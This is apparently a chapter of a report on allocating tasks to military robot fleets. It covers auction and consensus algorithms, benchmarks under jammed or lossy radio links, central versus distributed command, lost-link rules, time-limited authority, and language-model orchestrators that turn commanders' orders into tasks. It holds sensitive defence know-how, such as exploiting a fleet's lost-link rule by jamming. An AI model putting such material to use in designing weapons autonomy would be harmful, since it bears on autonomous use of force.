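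The auction's total score can be close to half the best possible. Suppose robot A scores 10 at site 1 and 9 at site 2, while robot B scores 9 at site 1 and 0 at site 2. The auction gives site 1 to robot A, which leaves site 2 for robot B and makes the total 10. Swapping the robots would give 18.

The percentage also depends on the designer's scoring formula. When the score is 20 minus the number of minutes, the survey auction reaches 92.5% of the best total. It would reach 99% if the formula started from 100 and only 84% if it started from 13, although the robots would fly the same routes each time. A supplier who quotes a percentage of the optimum should therefore also state the scoring formula.

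The guarantee also doesn't mean that every site gets a robot. If R2 needed 25 minutes to reach S3, its score there would be −5 and it would not bid. R1 and R3 already have sites, so S3 would remain uninspected. The auction would still score 29 out of a possible 40, which is more than half.

### Planning several sites ahead

The consensus-based bundle algorithm, or CBBA, is Choi and colleagues' version for robots that can take several tasks. Each robot builds a bundle, an ordered set of tasks it intends to do. It adds one task at a time, trying each candidate at every position in its route and choosing the one that raises its total score most. The robots then exchange lists as before.

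Suppose each robot in the survey may take two sites, and flying takes 5 minutes between S1 and S2, 4 between S2 and S3, and 8 between S1 and S3. The score for a site is now 20 minus the robot's arrival time in minutes.

| | First choice | Second choice | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | S1, 16 | S2, 11 | keeps S1 |
| R2 | S1, 15 | S2, 10 | keeps nothing |
| R3 | S2, 13 | S3, 9 | keeps both |

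When R2 loses S1 to R1, it must also release S2, even before comparing bids for it, because its bid of 10 for S2 assumed a stop at S1 on the way. Without that stop, R2 could reach S2 in 9 minutes instead of 10 and bid 11. That is still below R3's bid of 13, and R2's bid of 8 for S3 is below R3's 9, so R2 stays on the ground. The total is 38, while the best possible total is 41.

Because robots can withdraw bids in this way, a list that kept only the highest bids would include some that are no longer valid. The robots therefore also share timestamps, so newer information can replace older information even when the new bid is lower.

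The method depends on a condition called diminishing marginal gain: adding a task to a robot's bundle must never raise the robot's score for another task. Scores based on arrival time meet this condition here, since an extra stop can only delay the robot, but scores based on added travel do not. R3 needs 10 minutes to reach S3 from its starting point, but only 4 extra minutes once S2 is on its route, so its score for S3 would rise from 10 to 16. If R3 then lost S2, it would have to withdraw a bid of 16 that had already made the other robots stop bidding for S3, and the bidding might start again.

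The network also has to meet conditions. *Consensus-Based Dynamic Task Allocation for Multi-Robot System Considering Payloads Consumption* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of CBBA adapted at China's National University of Defense Technology. It assumes that the network doesn't change, that links work in both directions, and that every pair of robots is connected, either directly or through other robots. A fleet spread over hills may fail to meet one or more of these conditions for minutes at a time.

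The problem with added travel matters in practice because MinSum concerns travel, and the 50% guarantee does not apply to it. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues (2026) compared CBBA with exact solutions on 4,000 simulated maps, with teams of 5 to 20 robots and two to four tasks per robot. The shortest possible travel was a median of 81–84% of CBBA's travel, and in several settings some results fell below 65%.

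Their own method has robots bid for groups of neighbouring tasks. Each robot first links every task to its nearest neighbour and cuts the resulting network into chains. It can then claim all or part of a chain, or take over tasks from another robot if it can do them more efficiently. The median rose to about 97%, in no more rounds than CBBA needed. Every robot in these tests could talk directly to every other, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform over poor links.

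### One lost message

In the survey auction, suppose R2 never receives R1's bid of 16 for S1. R2's list still shows its own bid of 15 as the highest, so R2 flies to S1. R1 flies there too, R3 goes to S2, and no robot goes to S3, even though every robot has followed the rule correctly.

The duplicate is visible only when the robots' lists are compared. R1's list shows R1 at S1 and R2's shows R2 at S1, and each looks normal by itself. All three lists show a blank at S3, which is suspicious because the fleet has as many robots as sites and every robot is busy. A supervisor's screen should therefore compare the lists and count the sites with two owners and the sites with none. If it merges the lists and shows only the highest bid for each site, it will hide R2's mistake.

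R3 may prevent the error by forwarding what it has heard. If R1 sends its bid once, R3 forwards it once when it receives it, and each message has an independent 25% chance of being lost, then R2 misses both copies about 11% of the time. With 50% loss, this rises to 37.5%. The risk can be higher in practice because losses often come in bursts, and a hill or a jammer near R2 may block both copies. It would help if robots repeated a bid whenever they heard a lower claim for the same site. The asynchronous form of CBBA, in which robots don't wait for common rounds, has rules for selective rebroadcasts.

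The damage also depends on how soon R2 is told that R1 has already been to S1. If R2 is told when it reaches S1 after 5 minutes and flies on, it gets to S3 after 13 minutes, one minute later than planned. If it photographs S1 again and returns home, it misses S3.

### Solving the whole table on every robot

Robots can also divide the tasks without bidding. In a distributed Hungarian method, each robot collects the travel times for the whole fleet, solves the complete assignment problem and carries out only its own part. If all three robots have the same travel times and settle ties the same way, they each find the 20-minute MinSum plan.

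A newer version handles several tasks per robot by adding copies of each robot to the table until there are enough to cover all the tasks. It solves that larger table once, and each robot then works out an order for the tasks assigned to its copies.

The robots still need to exchange messages to keep their tables the same. Suppose R1 finds that its trip to S3 now takes 7 minutes instead of 9, but the others don't receive the update. Using its new table, R1 calculates that it should go to S3 and R3 should go to S2. R3, using the old table, still calculates that it should go to S3 itself. Both fly to S3, and no robot goes to S2.

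*Multi Robot Coordination in Highly Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes a simplified form in which each robot simulates the allocation of the whole team from a shared model of the world. The method fills roles in order of priority and gives each one to the best robot still free. This is simpler than the full Hungarian method, but the total score depends on the order. In the survey, filling S1 first gives 37, while filling S2 first gives 40. According to the paper, the robots should reach identical assignments because their world models are "probabilistically identical". Such models can still differ, which matters when messages are missing.

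### Six methods on failing radio links

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It compares six methods on the same 500 layouts of ten targets, with four simulated robots on a 19-by-19 grid. Lott and Honary ran each layout with perfect communication and with 24 kinds of degraded communication: eight levels each of independent losses, bursts of losses, and losses that grew with distance. The main study had 112,500 runs.

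Besides CBAA, an asynchronous bundle algorithm (ACBBA) and a distributed Hungarian method with copies (DMCHBA), they tested three methods that work differently:

- Performance Impact (PI) measures how much each target adds to a robot's route. When a robot loses a target, it removes only that target and rescores the rest, whereas ACBBA releases all later targets too.
- Hybrid Information and Plan Consensus (HIPC) has each robot plan for itself and for those neighbours whose behaviour it can predict. The robots then exchange claims, and each stops planning for neighbours that repeatedly depart from its predictions.
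- A decentralised genetic algorithm (DGA) keeps a collection of complete team plans on each robot and improves them by selection, recombination and random changes.

The travel and message figures below are averages over the 24 degraded conditions. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the robots planned before moving and half of all allocation messages were lost. A plan was complete if it gave every target to exactly one robot, and stable if it then stayed unchanged through repeated checks.

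| Method | Longest route, steps | Total travel, steps | Messages per step | Complete plans out of 100 | Stable plans out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBAA | 26.02 | 96.42 | 5.19 | not tested | not tested |
| ACBBA | 26.91 | 95.73 | 3.71 | 35 | 9 |
| PI | 29.05 | 105.92 | 2.48 | 18 | 3 |
| HIPC | 25.12 | 66.95 | 2.61 | 100 | 100 |
| DMCHBA | 24.78 | 89.99 | 2.08 | 100 | 100 |
| DGA | 24.49 | 67.22 | 3.38 | 5 | 4 |

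DGA and DMCHBA did best on MinMax, though the best and worst methods differed by only about 4.6 steps. The methods differed much more in total travel. HIPC and DGA were the top two methods in every degraded condition, partly because they gave most of the work to a few robots, as in the bundle example, where R2 stayed on the ground.

DGA ranked first on the longest route but almost last in planning before departure. In the planning test, a robot could adopt another's plan only after receiving every fragment of it, so heavy message loss stopped nearly all exchanges. With a quarter of messages lost, DGA produced no complete plans for 25 or 50 targets. During a mission, by contrast, the robots sent only changes to their own routes and kept moving on the best plan they had.

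Message loss could not affect DMCHBA's perfect score in the planning test, because every robot started with the same list of targets and robot starting positions, and the method sent no allocation messages. Once the robots were moving and had to learn each other's positions by radio, the average longest route grew from 22.1 steps with perfect links to 24.9 with 40% of messages lost. DMCHBA's robots also made an average of 1.7 repeat visits to finished targets per degraded mission, compared with about 1.35 for HIPC and DGA.

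Even with perfect communication links, PI found a complete plan in 97 of 100 cases, but the plan stayed stable in only 70. ACBBA produced stable plans in 98. A commander who sees a complete allocation on the screen therefore can't assume that it won't change.

Computing times varied even more than the routes. In the planning test with ten targets and perfect links, the median time was 4.9 milliseconds for DMCHBA and 1.35 seconds for DGA. With 50 targets, ACBBA needed about 310 seconds to settle a full plan in advance, but only about a quarter of a second of computing over an entire mission when its robots planned two targets ahead. These times come from Python programs on a laptop, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute values.

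The benchmark is a limited guide to military use. The main study had only four robots and no obstacles, nobody tried to deceive the fleet, and collision-avoidance messages always arrived. Supplementary tests used up to 24 robots, still on a grid, and the leading methods stayed the same. Lott and Honary didn't include a central planner for comparison. They also ended each mission only once the robots had visited every target, so abandoned targets counted as extra travel rather than as failures. A real fleet with an 18:00 deadline might return with a site uninspected.

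The rankings differed somewhat in earlier benchmarks. In one from 2020, with 50 layouts per condition, ACBBA had the best result for the longest route among five methods, but the test didn't include DGA or DMCHBA. A 2025 comparison also found DGA strongest on that measure. A ranking depends on which methods the researchers include, and a fleet's supplier would have to repeat such a test with that fleet's radios, terrain and number of robots.

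### Sending fewer messages

Frequent bidding uses radio capacity and battery power, so in an event-triggered method, robots send bids only when something important changes. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the method in *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) used 52% less communication than ordinary CBBA and allocated tasks equally well.

*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aznar, Pujol and Díez, 2026) uses four triggers. A robot starts an exchange when it has made a new plan, when its score for its main task has changed by more than a set amount, when it can beat another robot's bid by a clear margin, or when nothing has happened for a certain time. In the survey mission, a gust that adds half a minute to R2's trip would cause no message, but a nine-minute delay would. The required margin also discourages constant swapping of tasks, as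 it does with a central planner.

The waiting time in the fourth trigger adapts to the amount of conflict. Within fixed limits, a robot waits less before the next exchange if it has just lost several tasks, and longer if it has lost few. In Aznar and colleagues' simulations, the method completed about as many tasks as versions that communicated far more, and it often produced a tenth of the network traffic.

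But when R2 hears nothing from R1, it becomes harder to tell whether R1 has no news or its messages aren't arriving. After the lost bid for S1, robots with little news and a long waiting time might not exchange lists again until both had reached the site. The longest permitted wait should therefore be much shorter than the shortest trip that could be wasted. R2 takes 5 minutes to reach S1, so a limit of one minute would leave time to redirect it, while a limit of six would not.

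### Learned allocators

A learned allocator replaces some of these hand-written rules with a neural network. Engineers usually represent the mission as a graph, with robots and tasks as points and lines between those that affect each other. The network combines information from connected points and produces a choice or a score for each robot. In reinforcement learning, the training program runs the network on many simulated missions and adjusts it so that choices that earned a high reward become more likely.

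*HIPPO-MAT* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with GraphSAGE, a type of network that describes each point in a graph using its neighbours. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) extends the learning to messages and people. Its method, CommHG, uses one system to learn how humans should supervise, how robots should carry out tasks and when they should communicate.

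A trained network might learn patterns that nobody has written into a score, such as that robots sent through a certain valley tend to lose contact. The main objection is that the robots' choices may conflict. According to *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025), learned methods often struggle to guarantee that two robots won't take the same task or that the team will settle on an allocation, and they sometimes succeed less often than auctions. Aznar and colleagues write that such networks often lack the interpretability and guarantees that safety-critical missions require. Lott and Honary tested only methods without learning, so their benchmark can't show how learned methods compare.

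Some designers use a network to produce the scores and an auction to resolve the conflicts. Rodriguez and colleagues describe an extension of CBBA that does this, and it reduced average travel as the number of tasks grew. In the survey mission, a network might lower R1's score for S1 from 16 to 14 because it has learned to predict smoke there. R2 would then win S1 with 15, R1 would win S2 with 15 against R3's 13, and R3 would take S3. The fleet would fly the MinSum plan, and a reviewer could trace the change to R1's score for S1. But if the network wrongly gave every robot a score below zero for S3, no robot would bid for it, and the auction would finish normally but leave S3 unassigned.

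## Deciding which decisions are made centrally and which by the robots

Planners and auctions assign robots to sites. A fleet also needs a goal, limits on where it may go, routes, and a way to avoid collisions. A commander can keep some of these decisions and leave others to the robots, but must determine before launch how each decision will be made if the radio link fails.

### Four ways to command a swarm

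*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four models of command, from most to least centralised. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, was then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

| Model | Who decides | What the machines must communicate | What a commander can predict | Effect of losing a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | One planner, for every robot | Every robot's data to the planner, and tasks back | Each robot's task | Without the planner, no robot gets a new task |
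| Hierarchy | Squad leaders, under a higher controller | Data and tasks within each squad, and reports upward | Each squad's job | Without its leader, a squad gets no new tasks |
| Consensus | The robots, by voting or bidding | Votes or bids between robots | The rule for sharing tasks, but not always the result | The other robots can take over its tasks |
| Emergent coordination | Each robot, by reacting to its neighbours | Nothing directly, since robots watch each other or leave marks in their surroundings | At best, the general pattern | The others fill the gap only if their local rules lead them to it |

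Under central control, the planner can run on a computer at headquarters or on one of the robots. An enemy can destroy the robot doing the planning, so designers may set a rule for which robot takes over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, the full study behind their UNIDIR brief, give two possible rules: control passes to the robot with the lowest tail number, or to the one flying highest. Either works only if the new controller can do the planning. The rule must also cover a controller that has lost contact but is still working. If R1 is in charge and loses contact behind a hill, R2 takes over, and when R1 reappears both robots issue tasks. One remedy is to number each period of control and have robots ignore tasks from earlier periods.

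A hierarchy limits the damage from losing a single leader. If nine robots work in three squads of three, losing one squad leader leaves two robots without a leader and six unaffected, whereas losing a central planner would leave the whole fleet without new tasks. But every order must pass through an extra relay, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that the delay grows with the size of the group.

The auctions in the previous section are a form of consensus. A commander who knew the bidding rule and all the robots' data could predict the result, but a lost message might change it.

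Emergent coordination can work without messages. Each robot might follow a single rule: fly to the nearest site where you see no other robot, and stay there. With the survey's travel times and the flying times between sites from the bundle example, R1 reaches S1 after 4 minutes and R3 reaches S2 after 7. R2 also heads for S1, finds R1 there at minute 5, flies on to S2, finds R3 there at minute 10, and reaches S3 at minute 14. Every site gets a robot, but the robots fly 25 minutes in total instead of the planner's 20. If R1 crashes on the way, R2 stays at S1 and no robot goes to S3. Both surviving robots have followed the rule, but neither has the information to report that S3 has no robot.

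That example is small enough to work out by hand, but for larger groups, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found experts divided over whether emergent behaviour is inherently unpredictable or engineers can at least foresee its simpler forms. The robots are more predictable if the commander chooses among stored behaviours, but none of those behaviours may suit an unexpected situation.

The two researchers also ranked methods of control by resilience, predictability, human influence, speed and technical sophistication. No method ranked first on all five. The ranking is a judgement based on published work, 21 interviews and a focus group, because there were no operational swarms to measure.

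### One controller or many

Central control makes it much easier to find out who decided what. Suppose no robot visits S3. With a central planner, an investigator can open one log and find the travel times, the goal, the plan and the name of the officer who approved it. After an auction, the investigator has to compare three robots' lists, work out which messages each robot received, and correct for differences between their clocks. If R2 crashed, part of the record may be missing. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive, calls for weapons technology and data that the relevant staff can audit. The directive doesn't require central control, but a single log makes auditing easier.

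A single controller also keeps information about the whole fleet in one place, so a supervisor can correct a wrong travel time there, and an officer can see where every robot is due to go and take responsibility for the plan. But if the plan covers hundreds of robots and the officer had only a minute to read it, the officer is responsible in name only.

The main objection to central control is that the whole fleet depends on one machine and its communication links. In an article for the Association of the United States Army, Steven Park of the Army Research Laboratory's public affairs office calls a single command station a single point of failure. Scharre adds that a decentralised swarm has no central controller that an enemy could attack to cripple or hijack the whole swarm. A fault in software that every robot runs could still disable them all.

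Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet*, argue for distributed control with an imaginary battle between two fleets of 500 drones. One person controls the Blue fleet. The Red drones keep a shared picture of the battle over short-range links and divide the targets among themselves, so they can adapt even when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Emma Bates heads a company that licenses software for such systems, so she has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Blue also flies in pre-scripted formations, so it loses partly because nobody replans. Bates and Quick concede that central control is easier to scale up.

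Supporters of central planning and supporters of letting robots decide both claim their approach is faster, but they are measuring different things. Scharre writes that, with enough bandwidth, a central planner may reach a good plan sooner than robots that need several rounds of messages. Robots that decide for themselves react sooner to their immediate surroundings. A robot that meets smoke on the way to S2 can turn at once, even if the fleet then takes a while to agree on which robot should go there instead.

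Letting the robots make decisions doesn't guarantee that the fleet can operate under jamming either. Robots that bid for tasks still need links to one another, and a jammer close to the fleet may block those too. Robots that coordinate by watching each other avoid this problem, but their behavior is the hardest for a commander to predict.

Plans made by the robots themselves can be only modestly worse than a central plan. Park describes a method in which robots plan one after another, each taking account of the earlier plans, with the same 50% guarantee as the auctions. In the survey, if the robots each take the nearest free site in the order R1, R2, R3, they fly 23 minutes. If R2 chooses before R1, they fly 20 minutes, the same as in the central plan.

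### Dividing authority by decision

A commander can use different models for different decisions. Scharre suggests that robots could coordinate their immediate movements by local rules while a central program directs groups of them and people decide the strategy. For each decision, it helps to ask how soon it must be made, where the necessary information is, and whether a mistake could be undone.

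Collision avoidance has to happen on board. Two drones that fly toward each other at 15 metres per second each, from 90 metres apart, collide after three seconds. If it takes four seconds to report their positions, compute a new path and send it back, the instruction arrives too late. The goal of the survey, by contrast, may not change all afternoon, and only the commander knows why the pictures matter. A reasonable division for the survey mission would be:

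| Decision | With a working link | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The commander sets it | The last order stands until it expires |
| Area limits | The commander sets them, and each robot enforces them | No robot may widen them |
| Task assignment | The central planner assigns sites | Robots still in contact bid for unfinished sites |
| Route | Each robot chooses, within the area limits | No change |
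| Collision avoidance | Each robot decides | No change |
| Use of force | No robot has authority (the fleet is unarmed) | No change |

Area limits let a commander leave routes to the robots while keeping some control over where they go. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a group of 103 very small drones that choose their own paths in flight, its planners asked for a flight plan for each one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that the planners had to think instead of a "box" within which the drones could fly. Fighter pilots already search assigned areas for targets, so the idea was not entirely new. A box only works if each robot stores its limits on board. If R2 relies on headquarters to warn it that it is nearing the river, it may cross if the link fails.

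People and robots can also share a decision. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme called CODE that was meant to let groups of drones work together under one person's supervision, according to its *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*. The drones recommended actions, and the supervisor could approve them, reject them or order the drones to collect more data. In the Automotive Research Center's *Autonomous Multi-UAV Reconnaissance in a Complex Environment*, an American university project with Army participants, a platoon leader defines the reconnaissance tasks and the drones negotiate which of them does each one. This gives the drones more authority over task assignment, but a person still sets the goal.

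A military can centralise information without using a single planner for every robot. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that in June 2026 the Pentagon said it was building a network of AI agents to give commanders faster access to information, with human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". Once built, the network could serve as a shared command platform.

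The decision to use force is the hardest to assign. The same Bloomberg report says that an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That replaces human approval of each action with something closer to a veto, which depends on a working communications link. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which leaves open which decisions count as critical. An article in War on the Rocks would instead have people exercise their judgement when they authorise force, before a weapon is deployed, partly because communications in the Pacific may be unreliable. Authorising force in advance keeps a person responsible, but that person can't take account of anything that happens after launch, so the limits on the authorisation become very important.

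### A cancelled task and a broken link

Engineers program each robot with a lost-link rule, which sets what it does when it can no longer reach its commander. The robot can stop, return, continue its last task, or help the other robots reallocate the work. Aircraft stop by hovering, or by circling if they can't hover, and both use up fuel or battery. Returning saves the machine, but an enemy who knows the rule can send the fleet home by jamming its communications. Continuing gets the most work done when interruptions are short. Reallocating can also make up for a lost robot, if the remaining robots can still communicate with each other.

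Suppose the fleet is flying the MinSum plan, with R1 on its way to S2, R2 to S1 and R3 to S3. At minute 4 the commander learns that a rescue helicopter will land at S3 at minute 10 and cancels that inspection. The link to R3 fails just before the order arrives. R3 treats the link as lost after one minute of silence, so it applies its rule for a lost link at minute 5, when it is halfway to S3.

| Rule | What R3 does | Does a robot go to S3? |
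|---|---|---|
| Stop | Hovers five minutes short of S3 | No |
| Return | Flies back and lands at minute 10 | No |
| Continue | Arrives at minute 10, with the helicopter | Yes |
| Reallocate | Depends on what the other robots have heard | Possibly |

Under reallocation, R1 may have received the cancellation and can pass it to R3, which then turns back. If no robot received it, R3 flies on as it would under the continue rule. If only R3 received it, R3 drops S3 from its list, and R1 finds that S3 has no robot and flies there from S2, arriving at minute 9. The fleet resumes the cancelled task because its software treats a cancelled site like an abandoned one. To prevent this, a robot should keep the site on its list, marked as cancelled with the time of the order, and send that record to the others.

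A robot that stops or returns when the link fails complies with the cancellation only by chance. If the commander had cancelled nothing, it would have left S3 uninspected for no reason. Suppose the link fails on 20 missions out of 100, and on one of those 20 the robot also misses a cancellation. A rule to return would prevent one unwanted visit and give up 19 valid ones. Continuing is clearly better when the task is to photograph an empty site, but it may not be when an unwanted visit could bring down a helicopter.

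The commander also needs to predict what R3 will do. If the rule is to return, the helicopter can land on schedule. If the rule is to continue, the commander can ask the pilot to wait. With reallocation, the commander may not know which robots heard the order, so the pilot has to allow for a drone from either direction. The screen should therefore show the cancellation as "sent, not confirmed" until R3 acknowledges it. If it removes S3 from the list instead, the commander may tell the pilot that the site is clear.

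Drones that lost contact used to revert to their last programmed mission, but aircraft in DARPA's CODE program could share information and adapt as a team, according to DARPA (2019). In tests in Arizona, up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft started under a commander's supervision. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), they "retained mission plan intent" when communications failed and carried on without live human direction. In February 2019, six real drones flew four demonstration runs with up to 14 simulated aircraft.

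Both announcements come from the agency that ran the programme, and neither gives the number of tasks completed or missed. The drones in the 2019 demonstration had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for, and the threats were simulated. Neither announcement describes a case in which an order to cancel a task failed to reach the aircraft. In such a case, the aircraft would still be following an outdated intent, and better teamwork would make them more likely to carry out the cancelled task.

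The Automotive Research Center's project would have drones meet at agreed times and places to merge their data. A robot that had heard the cancellation could pass it on at a meeting. But meetings take time away from the mission, and this one would have to happen before minute 10 for R3 to turn back in time.

### Authority that expires

A commander can combine the advantages of continuing and returning by putting a time limit on each task. Suppose each message from the commander authorizes R3 to continue toward S3 for the next four minutes. R3 received its last message at minute 4, so it flies on until minute 8 and then turns back, two minutes short of the site. If the link recovers at minute 7, R3 receives the cancellation, or a renewal if the task is still valid.

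The time limit is the longest a robot can keep working on a cancelled task. If hills usually block the link for two minutes, a four-minute limit lets R3 keep flying until the link returns, while a one-minute limit would often send it home unnecessarily. A seven-minute limit would let it reach S3 before its authority ran out. The clock should start when the commander sends a message, because a late message would otherwise extend the robot's authority. Some permissions, such as those to avoid collisions and fly home, must not expire.

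The 2023 American directive sets a similar limit for weapons. An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so whoever commands the survey fleet would have to set their own limit.

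The Department of Defense's 2012 edition had a more specific rule for lost links. If communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform could select and engage on its own only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The 2023 edition omits that sentence, though it still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The 2023 wording may be out of date, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg report.

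### Robots and human subordinates

Armed forces have long delegated decisions to people they may be unable to contact. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates choose how to carry it out. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote the Indian armed forces' version, "centralised intent and decentralized execution". Scharre gives the example of the D-Day airdrop over Normandy, which scattered the paratroopers and wrecked detailed Allied plans. Small groups fought on with only a general idea of what their commanders wanted, and the Germans found them very hard to counter.

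A fleet can use parts of this method. Area limits work much as they do for a patrol, and stored behaviours resemble the standing procedures that soldiers learn for routine situations. Delegation also makes the fleet less dependent on constant data links. *Designing for Doctrine Decentralized Execution in Unmanned Swarms*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, warns against that dependence.

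But mission command relies on subordinates to understand an order's purpose. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say it is unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill". Even "look for red things" and "form a protective boundary" require someone to program what counts as a red thing or a boundary. Their study dates from 2020, and newer language software may handle the wording better, but a subordinate does more than understand the words. A soldier on the way to S3 who saw a helicopter descending there would probably guess that the plan had changed and stay clear. R3 would stay clear only if its designers had foreseen the situation or its software could draw the same conclusion.

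Soldiers can also question an order before they leave, and a commander learns in training how each of them tends to interpret orders. Two lieutenants who misunderstand an order will often do so in different ways, so one may notice the other's mistake. Robots with identical software are likely to misunderstand it in the same way. In Army AL&T's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre describes a more limited form of delegation in which people think about the mission and robots perform discrete tasks to support it.

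The comparison with a lieutenant fails most clearly over responsibility. A lieutenant can be held accountable for exceeding an order, but in 2019 the states that discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. If R3 flies into the helicopter's path, investigators will have to find out who chose its lost-link rule, and that may have been an engineer who knew nothing about the mission.

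## Turning a commander's order into tasks for machines

A planner needs tasks, limits and travel times in separate fields, but a commander under pressure usually gives the order as a sentence. An orchestrator turns that sentence into tasks for individual robots. In older control software, the operator does much of this work through menus and forms. Newer orchestrators use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, so the commander can speak or type an ordinary order. This saves time and training, but the software fills in the fields, and the commander may not know what it has put in them.

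### From a sentence to a mission

Suppose the commander of the survey fleet says, "Inspect all three sites within ten minutes and keep off the north road." A careful orchestrator would handle the order in nine steps:

| Step | What the software does with this order |
|---|---|
| 1. Interpret | Turns the speech into text and matches "all three sites" to S1, S2 and S3 on the map |
| 2. Extract the goal and limits | Records the photographs, the deadline and the forbidden road in separate fields |
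| 3. List the tasks | Creates one task per site |
| 4. Call an allocator | Passes the tasks, limits and travel times to a central planner, or starts an auction |
| 5. Check the plan | Compares every route and finishing time with the recorded limits, and with fixed limits such as the river |
| 6. Read back | Tells the commander the goal, limits, assignments and routes |
| 7. Obtain approval | Waits for a yes, a correction or a refusal |
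| 8. Send | Converts each task into the robot's own command format and waits for it to acknowledge |
| 9. Log | Stores the recording, the fields, the plan and the approval, with times |

Only the first three steps need a language model. Conventional software can do the rest, and engineers can test it in the usual ways. They can also restrict the model to a small command language and have the orchestrator reject anything outside it. If the model invents a site S4, for instance, the orchestrator rejects the order because the map has no S4.

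The fixed limits in step 5 should come from a file that the language model can't edit. The approval in step 7 should apply to one numbered version of the plan. Otherwise, if the wind changes while the commander is reading, the planner may replan and the fleet may fly a plan that nobody has seen. The log has to keep the commander's original words as well as the fields, or an investigator won't be able to tell whether the commander or the software made the mistake.

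### Translating the order or planning the mission

A language model that only translates the order stops after step 3, and a conventional planner decides which robot goes where. A model that also plans makes those assignments itself, and may choose routes and change them during the mission.

For the survey order, using the language model only for translation is the better design, because a conventional planner can already prove that its allocation is the best. A language model might find the same allocation, but someone would have to run the planner anyway to confirm it. Having the language model do the planning is more attractive when the mission doesn't fit any form that engineers have prepared, but then there may be no solver to check its answer.

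The boundary between the two roles is blurred, as the Pentagon's sample orders for its orchestrator competition show. "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (a USV is an unmanned surface vessel) can be entered into data fields almost word for word. Another sample tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", so someone must define a threat and decide what the vehicles do once one crosses. Strachan's *Team Players* gives a third, from the Defense Innovation Unit, which is to shadow a ship at twenty kilometres and avoid exposure to radar. If the ship's radar reaches thirty kilometres, the vehicles can't do both, and software that chooses between them is making a tactical decision.

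Even the survey order doesn't specify whether to use MinSum or MinMax, and the model shouldn't choose for the commander. The commander can set a default before the mission, or the orchestrator can leave the field blank and prompt the commander to choose.

### A dropped limit, an ambiguous phrase and an impossible deadline

If the ten minutes start at take-off and each photograph takes one minute, each robot has nine minutes for travel. The planner therefore uses the earlier MinMax plan and sends R1 to S3, R2 to S1 and R3 to S2. The last robot finishes its photograph at exactly minute 10.

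Suppose that R2's usual five-minute route to S1 runs above the north road, and that the way round takes eight minutes. If the language model omits the forbidden road from the record, the plan check still passes, because it compares the plan only with that record. With or without the limit, the best plan sends R1 to S3, R2 to S1 and R3 to S2, and only R2's route differs. A read-back that lists only the assignments would therefore seem correct, and R2 would fly along the road.

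A read-back that includes the limits would catch this error, but only if the software builds the read-back from the recorded fields. If the language model rephrases the commander's sentence instead, it may repeat "keep off the north road" even though the planner never received that limit. The orchestrator can also link each field to the words it came from and highlight any words not linked to a field. If headquarters had already stored the road as a fixed limit, the plan check would catch the error without the commander's help.

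"Keep off" is also ambiguous for an aircraft, because it may forbid only flying along the road, or crossing it as well. Suppose R1's route to S3 crosses the road, going round would take it 13 minutes, and the other two robots would need even longer. The fleet can then meet the deadline only if crossing is allowed. Both readings produce a valid record, so the plan check will not reject either one, whichever the model picks. Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, and that small differences in phrasing can change an order's meaning.

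Here the read-back has to be more precise than the order: "R1 will cross the north road once, and no robot will follow it." An orchestrator could also plan under both readings and ask the commander only if the plans differ. That avoids pointless questions but works only if the model detects both readings. It might miss the ambiguity in "within ten minutes", which could run from take-off or from when the commander finished speaking. In the second case, a thirty-second read-back would make this plan late, because it has no time to spare.

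The deadline becomes impossible if each photograph takes two minutes, because the earliest possible finish at S3 is then minute 11. In step 4, the planner finds that no allocation meets the deadline. It should report that S3 is the obstacle and that R1 could finish there at minute 11, so that the commander can extend the deadline or give up the site.

The planner detects the problem only if the model has recorded the deadline as a limit. If the model has recorded it as a preference, the commander will notice the late finish only if the read-back shows the finishing time beside the deadline. A language model that does the planning itself could present a plan and wrongly state that it takes ten minutes. Recalculating the times in step 5 would expose the error.

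All of this depends on the commander listening to the read-back. People who must approve many plans may stop listening.

### How much a solver can repair

Work on spoken and written orders for robots began before the current language models. Strachan describes the US Army's Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, which used statistical classifiers to infer what a soldier meant. Two newer university systems, Word2Wave and OceanChat, use language models to turn instructions into structured mission plans for underwater vehicles. Other researchers have explored a supervisory program that takes general guidance from one operator, generates the tasks itself and assigns roles to a team of such vehicles.

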